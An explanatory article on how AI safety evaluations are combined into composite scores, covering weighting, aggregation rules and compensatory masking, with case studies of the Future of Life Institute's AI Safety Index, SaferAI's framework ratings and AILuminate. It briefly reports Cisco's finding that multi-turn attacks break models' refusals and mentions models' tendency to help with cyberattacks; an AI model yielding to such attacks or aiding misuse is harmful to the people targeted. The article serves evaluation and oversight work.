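# Overall scores or separate results: how AI safety evaluations are combined, compared over time and tied to behaviour

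## What an overall safety score is and how one is built

AI safety evaluators test AI systems, and sometimes the companies behind them, for harmful behaviour and for safeguards against it. They check, for example, whether a model will help with a cyberattack, whether its answers are true, whether it refuses harmless requests because they look harmful (over-refusal), and how a company governs its own research. Each of these areas is called a domain. An evaluator with results from several domains can publish them as a composite score, which is one number or grade computed from the separate results, or as a profile, which lists the result for each domain without an overall score.

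Suppose an evaluator tests two systems, A and B, in three domains and scores each from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A gets 95 for truthfulness, 95 for over-refusal and 20 for cyber misuse. B gets 70 in all three. The profile shows that A is weak on cyber misuse, but it does not rank the two systems. A composite ranks them, but which one comes out ahead depends on choices the evaluator makes in building it.

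Long before AI, statisticians argued about whether to combine separate results into one score, over indices that compare countries. The main guide to building such indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It quotes Sharpe's description of two camps. The "aggregators" believe that a single summary number can capture something real and that it wins the attention of the media and policy makers. The "non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the dispute. It says that a composite is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, but that it may disguise serious failings in some dimensions.

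The handbook sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. Four tasks within those steps affect the final score most, and each involves a value judgement: choosing which results to include, putting them on one scale, weighting them and combining them.

### Choosing the results

The OECD handbook says a builder should start from what is desirable to measure, not from the data available. Leaving a domain out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the evaluator drops cyber misuse from the example, A scores 95 and B scores 70.

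Evaluators must make a similar choice when data are missing. The handbook gives the example of a survey where people with high incomes are less likely to report them, and notes that no statistical test can reveal this kind of gap. An AI developer that withholds a bad test result would create the same problem. The evaluator can count the missing result as a zero, fill it with an average or leave it out, and the developer fares very differently depending on the choice.

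The builder also has to know what kind of fact each result records. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its propensity or disposition (what it tends to do). In cyber misuse, for example, the ability to write a working attack program is a capability, while a tendency to write one for any stranger who asks is a disposition. If an evaluator asks the model whether it would help such a stranger, its answer is a self-report. What the model does when it receives the request, in a test or in ordinary use, is observed behaviour. Evaluators can't observe a disposition directly, so they infer it from behaviour across many situations.

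*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that capability alone is a poor guide to conduct, because some failures come from a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Romero and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a program to predict whether models would answer questions correctly. The program first used only the mental demands of each question, and then also used estimates of the models' propensities. One propensity, the tendency to answer without the necessary information, made a difference on tests where half of the questions could not be answered from the supplied passage.

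### Putting results on one scale

Safety results come in different units, such as a percentage of requests refused, a letter grade or a count of successful attacks. The builder first has to convert them so that a higher score always means a better result. For example, if a model refuses 5% of harmless requests, the evaluator turns the 5 into a 95, because a low over-refusal rate is good. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows that averaging refusal and over-refusal tests scored in opposite directions cancels part of what they have in common.

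The next step is to give the results a comparable range. A common method is min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest observed score from each score and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest. The best system on each test then gets 1 and the worst gets 0. On the original scale, A and B both averaged 70. After scaling, A gets 1, 1 and 0, and B gets 0, 0 and 1, so A now averages 0.67 and B averages 0.33. A leads because a gap of 25 points in truthfulness now counts for as much as a gap of 50 points in cyber misuse.

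In *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) compare five methods for scaling measures of privacy risk and usefulness, which trade off against each other in anonymised data. They find that none has all four of the properties they want, which include a fixed range and a threshold that means the same thing on every measure. They also point out that scaling implicitly sets how much each measure contributes to a composite score.

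Dominance avoids this problem. A system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and no rescaling that keeps each measure's order can change that. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so any ranking of the two has to come from the evaluator's scale, weights and combining rule. But as Thees and colleagues observe, the more measures there are, the less often any option dominates another, so a reader who wants a ranking may not get one.

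### Weighting the results

A weight is the share that a result has in a composite. The OECD handbook states that "weights are essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them, and this includes equal weights. Giving every test the same weight can also give topics unequal weights. Suppose the evaluator gives the same weight to four truthfulness tests, one over-refusal test and one cyber test. Truthfulness then makes up two-thirds of the composite. If A scores 95 on each of the first five tests and 20 on the cyber test, its average is 82.5, well ahead of B's 70.

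The weights in a weighted average set how many points in one domain make up for a point lost in another, though people usually think of them as statements of importance. If truthfulness has a weight of 0.4 and cyber misuse has 0.2, one extra point of truthfulness makes up for two lost points on cyber misuse. An evaluator may well believe that truthfulness matters more without accepting that trade. In the example with A and B, A's average is 95 minus 75 times the weight on cyber misuse (with the rest of the weight on the other two domains), so A leads when that weight is below one-third and B leads when it is above.

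The handbook compares five weighting methods on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. Norway comes fifth when each country gets the weights most favourable to it, twelfth under equal weights and sixteenth when the weights come from pairwise comparisons of the indicators. Finland comes first under all five methods. The top of a ranking can therefore stay the same under different weights while lower places change considerably, and only testing other weights shows which places depend on the method.

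AI evaluators face the same decisions. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents, combines up to three scores for each task in a weighted sum: whether the agent avoided the harmful outcome, whether it showed awareness of the threat, and how useful its work was. The paper explains that the first score has the largest weight because it directly verifies whether harm was prevented, which is a sensible reason. But in tasks that use all three scores, an agent that causes the harm can still earn points for awareness and usefulness.

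*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project tied to the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, leaves one weight adjustable on the dashboard. It combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, on the reasoning that the same harmful tendency may matter more in a more capable model:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

For a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, changing only *w* moves the result from 90 at *w* = 0 to 60 at *w* = 0.5 and 40 at *w* = 1.

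### Combining the results

The scores in n domains are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and their weights, which add up to 1, are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. Most overall scores combine the domain scores using one of three rules.

Weighted arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Weighted geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

Minimum: the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

With equal weights, the example comes out as follows.

| Rule | System A (95, 95, 20) | System B (70, 70, 70) |
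|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | about 56.5 | 70 |
| Minimum | 20 | 70 |

The arithmetic mean is a compensatory rule because a good result in one domain can make up for a bad one in another, point for point if the weights are equal. The minimum is non-compensatory, so a higher truthfulness score cannot raise A's overall score above 20.

The geometric mean lies between them, making compensation harder without ruling it out. If cyber misuse has a weight of only 0.1, A's geometric mean is about 81 and A beats B comfortably. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the geometric mean as non-compensatory, because a score close to zero in one part pulls the whole result towards zero. The OECD handbook's term, "in-between solution", is a better description.

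Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places all three rules in one family, the generalised means. With equal weights, the evaluator raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. Lowering *p* reduces how much a high score can offset a low one. The result is the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity.

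Fourati's example concerns capability, not safety. Across ten mental abilities, OpenAI's GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58 and a geometric mean of 16. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and a single zero would make the true geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a very small positive number, so the 16 depends on how small that number is.

The choice of rule also affects what a developer has reason to fix. If A's cyber score rises from 20 to 30, its arithmetic mean rises by 3.3 points, the same as for a ten-point gain in any other domain. Its geometric mean rises by about 8 points and its minimum by 10. A developer who wants a better grade therefore has more reason to work on the weakest domain if the grade is a geometric mean or a minimum.

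Using the minimum also has drawbacks. A system that scores 20 in only one domain gets the same overall score as a system that scores 20 in all of them. Fourati notes that the overall score rises only when the weakest domain improves. It also depends on a single test, so if a faulty grading program produced A's 20, the overall score would be equally wrong. Evaluators sometimes combine the minimum with the average for this reason. The worst-case setting of *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* takes a model's lowest score on each test item across several conditions, then averages those lowest scores over a group of items. This prevents a better response to the same item from offsetting a bad one, though high scores on other items can still offset a low score.

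### Why no set of weights solves the problem

Giving the critical domain a large weight does not make an average safe to rely on. Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that, for any weighted average of two or more domains with weights all above zero, one system can have a higher average than another but a lower score in the critical domain, whichever domain that is. Lonkar calls this compensatory masking.

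To prove this, suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the critical domain has weight *w*, which is less than 1 because the other domains also have some weight. If the first system scores 0 in the critical domain and 1 in every other, its weighted average is 1 − *w*. If the second system scores *b* in every domain, its average is *b*. For any *b* above 0 and below 1 − *w*, the first system ranks higher, although it fails the critical domain completely and the second does not.

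Giving a critical domain more weight reduces the scope for masking but never eliminates it. If the domain has a weight of one-third, a system that fails it completely can still outrank one that scores 66 out of 100 in every domain. With a weight of 0.9, it can outrank a system with the same score in every domain only if that score is below 10.

Lonkar's paper is theoretical and is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof does not depend on that setting. Lonkar concludes that a composite score cannot by itself certify that a system meets a safety requirement, but that evaluators may still use one to rank systems that have already met a separate limit for each critical kind of error.

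Even the minimum does not always rank systems by the critical domain. A system with 50 in both of two domains has a higher minimum than a system with 60 in the critical domain and 40 in the other. But unlike any average, the minimum guarantees that none of a system's domain scores is below its overall score.

Averaging also discards information that someone may need later. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a report has to keep the detail that later claims will depend on. A company that receives only the figure of 70 cannot tell whether it has bought A or B, which matters a great deal if the system will have access to a computer network. The OECD handbook recommends publishing the parts along with the whole, and recomputing the composite with other weights and rules to show how far the ranking moves. The OECD followed these steps in later composites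 of its own, but still warned that users often misinterpret such indexes because they cannot see what went into them.

### Effects of one trait, or parts of a definition

Lonkar's proof does not show how often real systems have profiles like A's. If systems that do well in one domain nearly always do well in the others, such profiles will be rare and an average will lose little information. Whether an evaluator should expect this depends on what the index is supposed to be.

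In a reflective index, the parts are effects of one underlying trait. For example, five sets of harmful requests, written by different teams, might all be meant to measure a model's tendency to refuse. If they work, their results should rise and fall together. The sets are more or less interchangeable, so dropping one makes the score less reliable (less likely to come out the same on a repeat) but doesn't change what it measures. Averaging is well justified here because the errors of the individual tests partly cancel out.

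In a formative index, the parts define the thing measured. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a guide for health researchers, gives the example of a stress measure that asks about job loss, divorce and a death in the family. These events need not occur together, so a person who reports only one of them has not answered inconsistently. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes both reflective and formative models for AI testing and treats the formative one as a weighted score of its parts.

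Only a reflective index needs correlated parts. Low correlation is not a defect in a formative index, so the usual statistics of internal consistency, which check how closely the parts move together, don't apply to it. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns against deleting parts on statistical grounds when they belong to the definition. Changing the parts or weights of a composite changes what it means. If an evaluator removed cyber misuse because it correlated poorly with truthfulness, the remaining parts would be more closely correlated, but the index would measure something different.

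Kruasom points out that test results can move together because the tests share a method or similar wording, so high correlation does not prove that the tests measure a single trait. An evaluator who believes that one latent factor, an unobserved trait, explains the results of a set of safety tests needs a theory of that trait as well as the correlations.

Many overall safety scores are better understood as formative, especially those that grade a company on its governance as well as its models. If an index is reflective, A's 20 on the cyber test is a reason to suspect the test, or to doubt that the three domains share a trait at all, because it is so far out of line with the other results. If the index is formative, A may simply be truthful, rarely refuse harmless requests and be easy to misuse for cyberattacks. No statistic can then determine how much the 20 should count, so whoever sets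 the weights has to decide and give reasons.

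## Grading companies: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades the leading AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. This is a formative index, so someone has to decide how much each part counts. The institute leaves much of that decision to a panel of experts, who weigh the evidence as they see fit and submit letter grades.

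For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test it.
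- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): the policy in which a company explains how it will identify, measure and treat catastrophic risks, and who decides.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
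- Information sharing (10): disclosure of how models should behave, voluntary pledges, incident reporting and the company's stance on regulation.

### From evidence to a letter

Each indicator in this index is a collection of facts about a company and has no score of its own. The institute's staff gathered the facts up to 3 June 2026, mostly from documents the companies had released, along with benchmark results and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often struggles to tell whether a company does little or just doesn't disclose much of what it does.

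The reviewers then read the evidence for the domains they know and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The grading sheets describe absolute standards, so reviewers don't grade companies relative to each other. The sheets set no weights for the indicators within a domain, and each reviewer decides which facts matter most.

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the scale that American universities use: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then takes the arithmetic mean of the six domain scores.

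The institute then converts the result back into a letter, using each grade's value as the minimum score for that grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. Any score below 0.7 is an F. All 17 overall grades in the December 2025 and July 2026 editions fit this rule, although the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a coarser scale with no pluses or minuses.

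The averaging gives every domain a weight of one-sixth, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer treated all the indicators in a domain as equally important, each of the four on existential safety would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing only 1/60. The real weights may be quite different and may vary between reviewers. Outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

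### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
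| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The weights hardly affect the order of the top four companies. By letter grade, Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI does at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats Meta in every domain. The institute reports that OpenAI is slightly ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment, where both have a C+, so an evaluator would have to weight that domain heavily to rank OpenAI first. The order lower down is sensitive to the weights, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, and both do better than Meta on current harms and worse in most other domains.

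The averages hide low grades in existential safety, the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ there, and the reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy. The two scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. If the institute dropped this domain, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI about 2.4, a C+. The D+ therefore lowers each company's overall grade by only one step, because better marks in other domains keep the average up.

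Ranking the companies by their lowest domain grade instead of the published average removes Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI. The two tie on D+, Google DeepMind follows with a D, and the other six tie on F.

This ranking by worst domain, however, depends only on existential safety, which is the lowest or joint-lowest grade at all nine companies. It puts Meta level with Mistral, although Meta has the better grade in each of the other five domains. A reader who cares mainly about loss of control over future systems might accept that, but someone looking for an employer with decent whistleblower protection would not.

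### Which changes between editions are real

The institute has published the index four times, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. It says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time, but each edition has changed something. For the first, seven experts graded six companies. The July 2025 edition had 34 indicators. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the December edition, dropped two of these because the institute could not repeat the underlying tests on newer models, and added others, including three on voluntary pledges, for a total of 35. The institute also began briefing reviewers on Chinese regulation, and two new experts joined the panel.

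More changed between December 2025 and July 2026:

- The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in current harms, so the indicators in the other five domains stayed the same.
- Two of the eight reviewers left and one new reviewer joined, so six experts served on both panels.
- Mistral entered the index.
- Meta answered the survey for July but not for December, and xAI did the reverse.
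- The July grading sheets included new US state laws on AI as background, which may have raised what reviewers expected.
- The companies had released new flagship models, a change that the index is supposed to pick up.

The letter boundaries stayed the same. The table compares the eight companies that appear in both editions.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Domain grades up / same / down |
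|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | -0.01 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | -0.03 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | -0.07 | 1 / 4 / 1 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | -0.24 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | -0.11 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | -0.52 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
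| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | -0.55 | 0 / 2 / 4 |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means almost nothing. The boundary is at 2.3, and OpenAI was just above it in December and just below it in July. The July report's table gives OpenAI a C, but the text of its results chapter gives a C+ for the same 2.28. If three reviewers graded each domain (the minimum the institute set in December), OpenAI's score would be based on 18 letter grades. One reviewer lowering two of those grades by a single step would be enough to produce the drop, and changing one member of the panel could easily have that effect.

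OpenAI's average stayed nearly constant, but some of its domain grades changed more. Its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+, a loss of more than 0.3 points, while its grades for current harms and existential safety each rose. Under the worst-domain rule, OpenAI improved from D to D+. Anthropic's risk assessment grade also fell from B to C+, on the same six indicators. Either both companies tested their newer models less well or the reviewers expected more of them, and the published grades don't show which.

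Meta's rise and xAI's fall are easier to believe because both are large and both remain when current harms, the domain with the new indicators, is left out. Meta published a more detailed safety framework between the editions, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-. However, some of the movement comes from the survey. Answering it is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence for other domains. xAI's information-sharing grade dropped from C to D in the edition for which it did not answer the survey. This drop reflects a real change in what xAI discloses, but it is weaker evidence of a change in how safely xAI works.

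DeepSeek had the largest fall, and it is the hardest to interpret. The company answered neither survey, and its governance grade went from D to F. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with so little evidence. Some found hardly anything to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. A panel with a few more reviewers who held the first view would give lower grades on the same evidence.

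The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Nobody disputes this change, but the grades barely reflect it. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. Meta's also rose, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, which presumably made up for the lost pledge. A strength can therefore offset a weakness within a single domain grade, before anyone calculates an average.

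The institute could answer some of these questions with data it already has. Six reviewers graded for both editions, so it could recompute both sets of scores from their grades alone, without naming anyone. It could also ask the current panel to regrade a few of the December evidence sheets to check whether grading standards have changed.

### Two ratings with narrower aims

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, used a much more explicit method on a narrower subject. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, they scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria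 have fixed weights within four dimensions, which count equally.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. That is a more useful target than 100%, because at least one company has already adopted each of those provisions.

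They published all 780 scores with the passage and the reasoning behind each one, so anyone can try a different rule for combining them. If each company is ranked by its weakest dimension, OpenAI (28%) overtakes Anthropic (21%). xAI drops from joint eighth to joint last with Cohere because it scores only 5% for risk treatment, the measures that keep a risk at an acceptable level.

But a high score on this scale means only that a company has written down the right commitments. It doesn't show whether a threshold is too high to be useful or whether the company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document on the model's tests and limits) despite committing to share its evaluation results.

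The third rating measures only openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 for what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which the researchers describe as a deterioration.

The comparison is less reliable than the headline suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the team added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that this was the first edition to change the original indicators.

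The four newcomers can't plausibly explain the whole fall. The average across all 13 companies was 40, so the other nine could have averaged 58 only if the newcomers had scored about zero. Companies already in the index also dropped sharply. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. It is unclear how much of each drop comes from companies disclosing less and how much from harder questions. Scoring the same companies on only the unchanged indicators would give a clearer answer.

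### Why raters disagree about the same company

*Aggregate Confusion*, by the economists Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, examines a similar problem in the ratings investors use to judge how sustainable a company is. It identifies three sources of disagreement between raters. They may cover different attributes (scope), assess the same attribute differently (measurement), or disagree about how important each attribute is (weight).

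Much of the disagreement between ratings of AI companies comes from differences in what the ratings cover. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to having read only the companies' safety frameworks, while other raters also count things like safety research and model cards.

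Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also grades safety frameworks separately, and for that domain it uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators. The December 2025 edition makes a good comparison because it is the closer of the two in date.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
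| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | 1.17 | D+ | 16% |

Even on frameworks alone, the institute's reviewers graded Google DeepMind level with Anthropic and a whole letter above Meta. Changing the weights of SaferAI's four dimensions can't produce this result. Anthropic beats Google DeepMind in three of them and ties with it at 21% in risk analysis, so the two are level only if risk analysis gets all the weight. Meta, which scores 27% in risk analysis, would then be ahead of both. The institute's reviewers must therefore have judged the content of the frameworks differently from SaferAI, unless the two groups read different versions.

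The methods make such a difference likely. SaferAI's researchers went through the text with a checklist and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". An expert who gives one letter grade for the whole domain is freer to credit a framework that seems sound overall, and may also be influenced by what they know about the company. Neither reading is wrong, but SaferAI's is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know what a company has bound itself to do, while the panel's may be a better guide to the quality of the thinking behind the document.

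Weights matter more when scores are close. Raising the weight of risk treatment in SaferAI's total from 25% to 35%, and splitting the rest equally among the other categories, would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

Raters also differ in how they treat a company that has not published a safety framework. Mistral and five other companies promised to publish one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not done so. Stelling and colleagues left out all six, whereas the institute gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks. If SaferAI had scored each of the six as zero, its median would have been 13.5% instead of 18%.

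### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the July 2026 index, the first to include it, and rejected the method. It releases many of its models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. In a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that the businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The news agency AFP reports in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* that Mistral considers the index designed for closed models and says it penalises open ones.

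Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he had expected more from a European company, given Europe's work on AI regulation. He told AFP, as NDTV reported, that the institute had contacted Mistral many times but got no answer to its survey. Mistral says it complies with the EU's AI law.

Tegmark explains in his reply why the institute had little evidence on Mistral, but he doesn't address whether the indicators suit open models. Some plainly suit them badly. One covers whether a company prevents fine-tuning from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. For another, the institute asks for the standing instructions a company gives its model, but anyone who downloads a model can write those themselves.

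Most of the index is unrelated to this distinction, though. A company that releases open models can still have a whistleblowing policy, test for dangerous capabilities before release and publish a safety framework. As Boursorama points out, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release many open models, and all three finished above Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. The objection might justify a somewhat higher grade for Mistral, but it can't explain the company's F in five of the six domains.

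There is also a disagreement about values, which changing the indicators would not resolve. If open release makes misuse easier because anyone can strip out the safeguards, a lower grade for it reflects a real risk rather than bias. Mistral argues that the concentration of power in a few companies is itself a danger. If so, an index without a domain for it leaves out something that counts in Mistral's favour. In Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's terms, this is a dispute about scope, and it depends on what one thinks a safe AI industry would look like.

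The institute isn't neutral on that question. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share those concerns. Two of the 37 indicators record how companies respond to the institute itself. One is whether they answered its survey, and the other is whether they endorsed its October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Both are in the information-sharing domain, and with equal weights they would make up only a thirtieth of the overall score. But they make it easier for a company with a bad grade to dismiss the index as advocacy.

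### The case for a public grade

The main argument for publishing a single grade is that companies care about it. Journalists can put a C+ in a headline and job applicants can quickly compare it with a D, which they can't do with 37 sets of facts. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. They add that comparing companies shows what is feasible, since a company can hardly call a safeguard impractical if a competitor has already adopted it. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it, up from almost none at first.

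The record so far supports this argument only modestly. Five companies answered the survey for each of the last two editions, while the number graded rose from eight to nine. Among the eight companies graded both times, the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39, though the change of panel makes that comparison uncertain. Four leading companies weakened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them. Meta started answering the survey and improved its framework, but the index may have had little influence on these changes, since laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish a framework.

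A grade can also push companies towards the wrong work. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. The institute's averaging adds to the problem, because a one-point gain in any domain raises the overall score by a sixth of a point. On its website, the institute lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". For several companies, the list includes publishing a whistleblowing policy, which is far easier than working out how to control a system more capable than its makers. A company that only wants a better grade will start with the policy. The institute could remove this shortcut by also requiring a minimum grade in existential safety for, say, an overall C. With that minimum set at C-, none of the nine companies would have received a C or better in July 2026.

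## One score from model tests: AILuminate and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade companies mainly on documents. Other evaluators send test prompts to the models and score the answers. Two public indices each reduce those answers to one overall result. AILuminate grades chatbots on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which is unrelated to the institute's index, gives models a number.

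Independent tests like these fill a gap in what developers publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but that responsible AI benchmarking, though growing, is not keeping up with the technology.

### How AILuminate produces a grade

MLCommons, an industry consortium that began with benchmarks of computing speed, develops AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that builds tools for testing AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards. Five concern serious crime and violence: violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex crime, child sexual exploitation, and indiscriminate weapons. The others are self-harm and suicide, hate, sexual content, defamation, privacy breaches, misuse of intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections,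 money, health and law.

An assessment standard defines each hazard and explains which answers count as violations. MLCommons keeps two sets of prompts designed to draw out such answers, a practice set and a hidden one. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, with no follow-up. A group of language models fine-tuned for this task then judges whether each answer is a violation. People rate a small percentage of the answers to check the models' judgments.

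The percentage of violating answers determines the grade. Each system gets an overall grade and one for each hazard, so AILuminate publishes both a composite and a profile. The overall percentage is compensatory, so good results on other hazards can hide poor results on one. If each hazard had the same number of prompts, a chatbot that gave violating answers to 12% of the weapons prompts and to none of the others would have an overall rate of 1%. A chatbot that gave violating answers to 1% of the prompts for every hazard would have the same overall rate.

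MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* acknowledges that the results are quite uncertain. A different sample of prompts could change them, the judges make mistakes, and a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently next time. The prompts are also artificial, and real users who mean harm can keep trying after a refusal. The security company Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the models' ranking differed between the two, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

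### What a relative grade means

AILuminate's grades generally depend on how the share of prompts to which a chatbot gives violating answers compares with a reference model's share, rather than on the chatbot's share alone. MLCommons builds this reference from the two best-performing "accessible" systems, meaning models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A grade of Good means a system is competitive with the reference.

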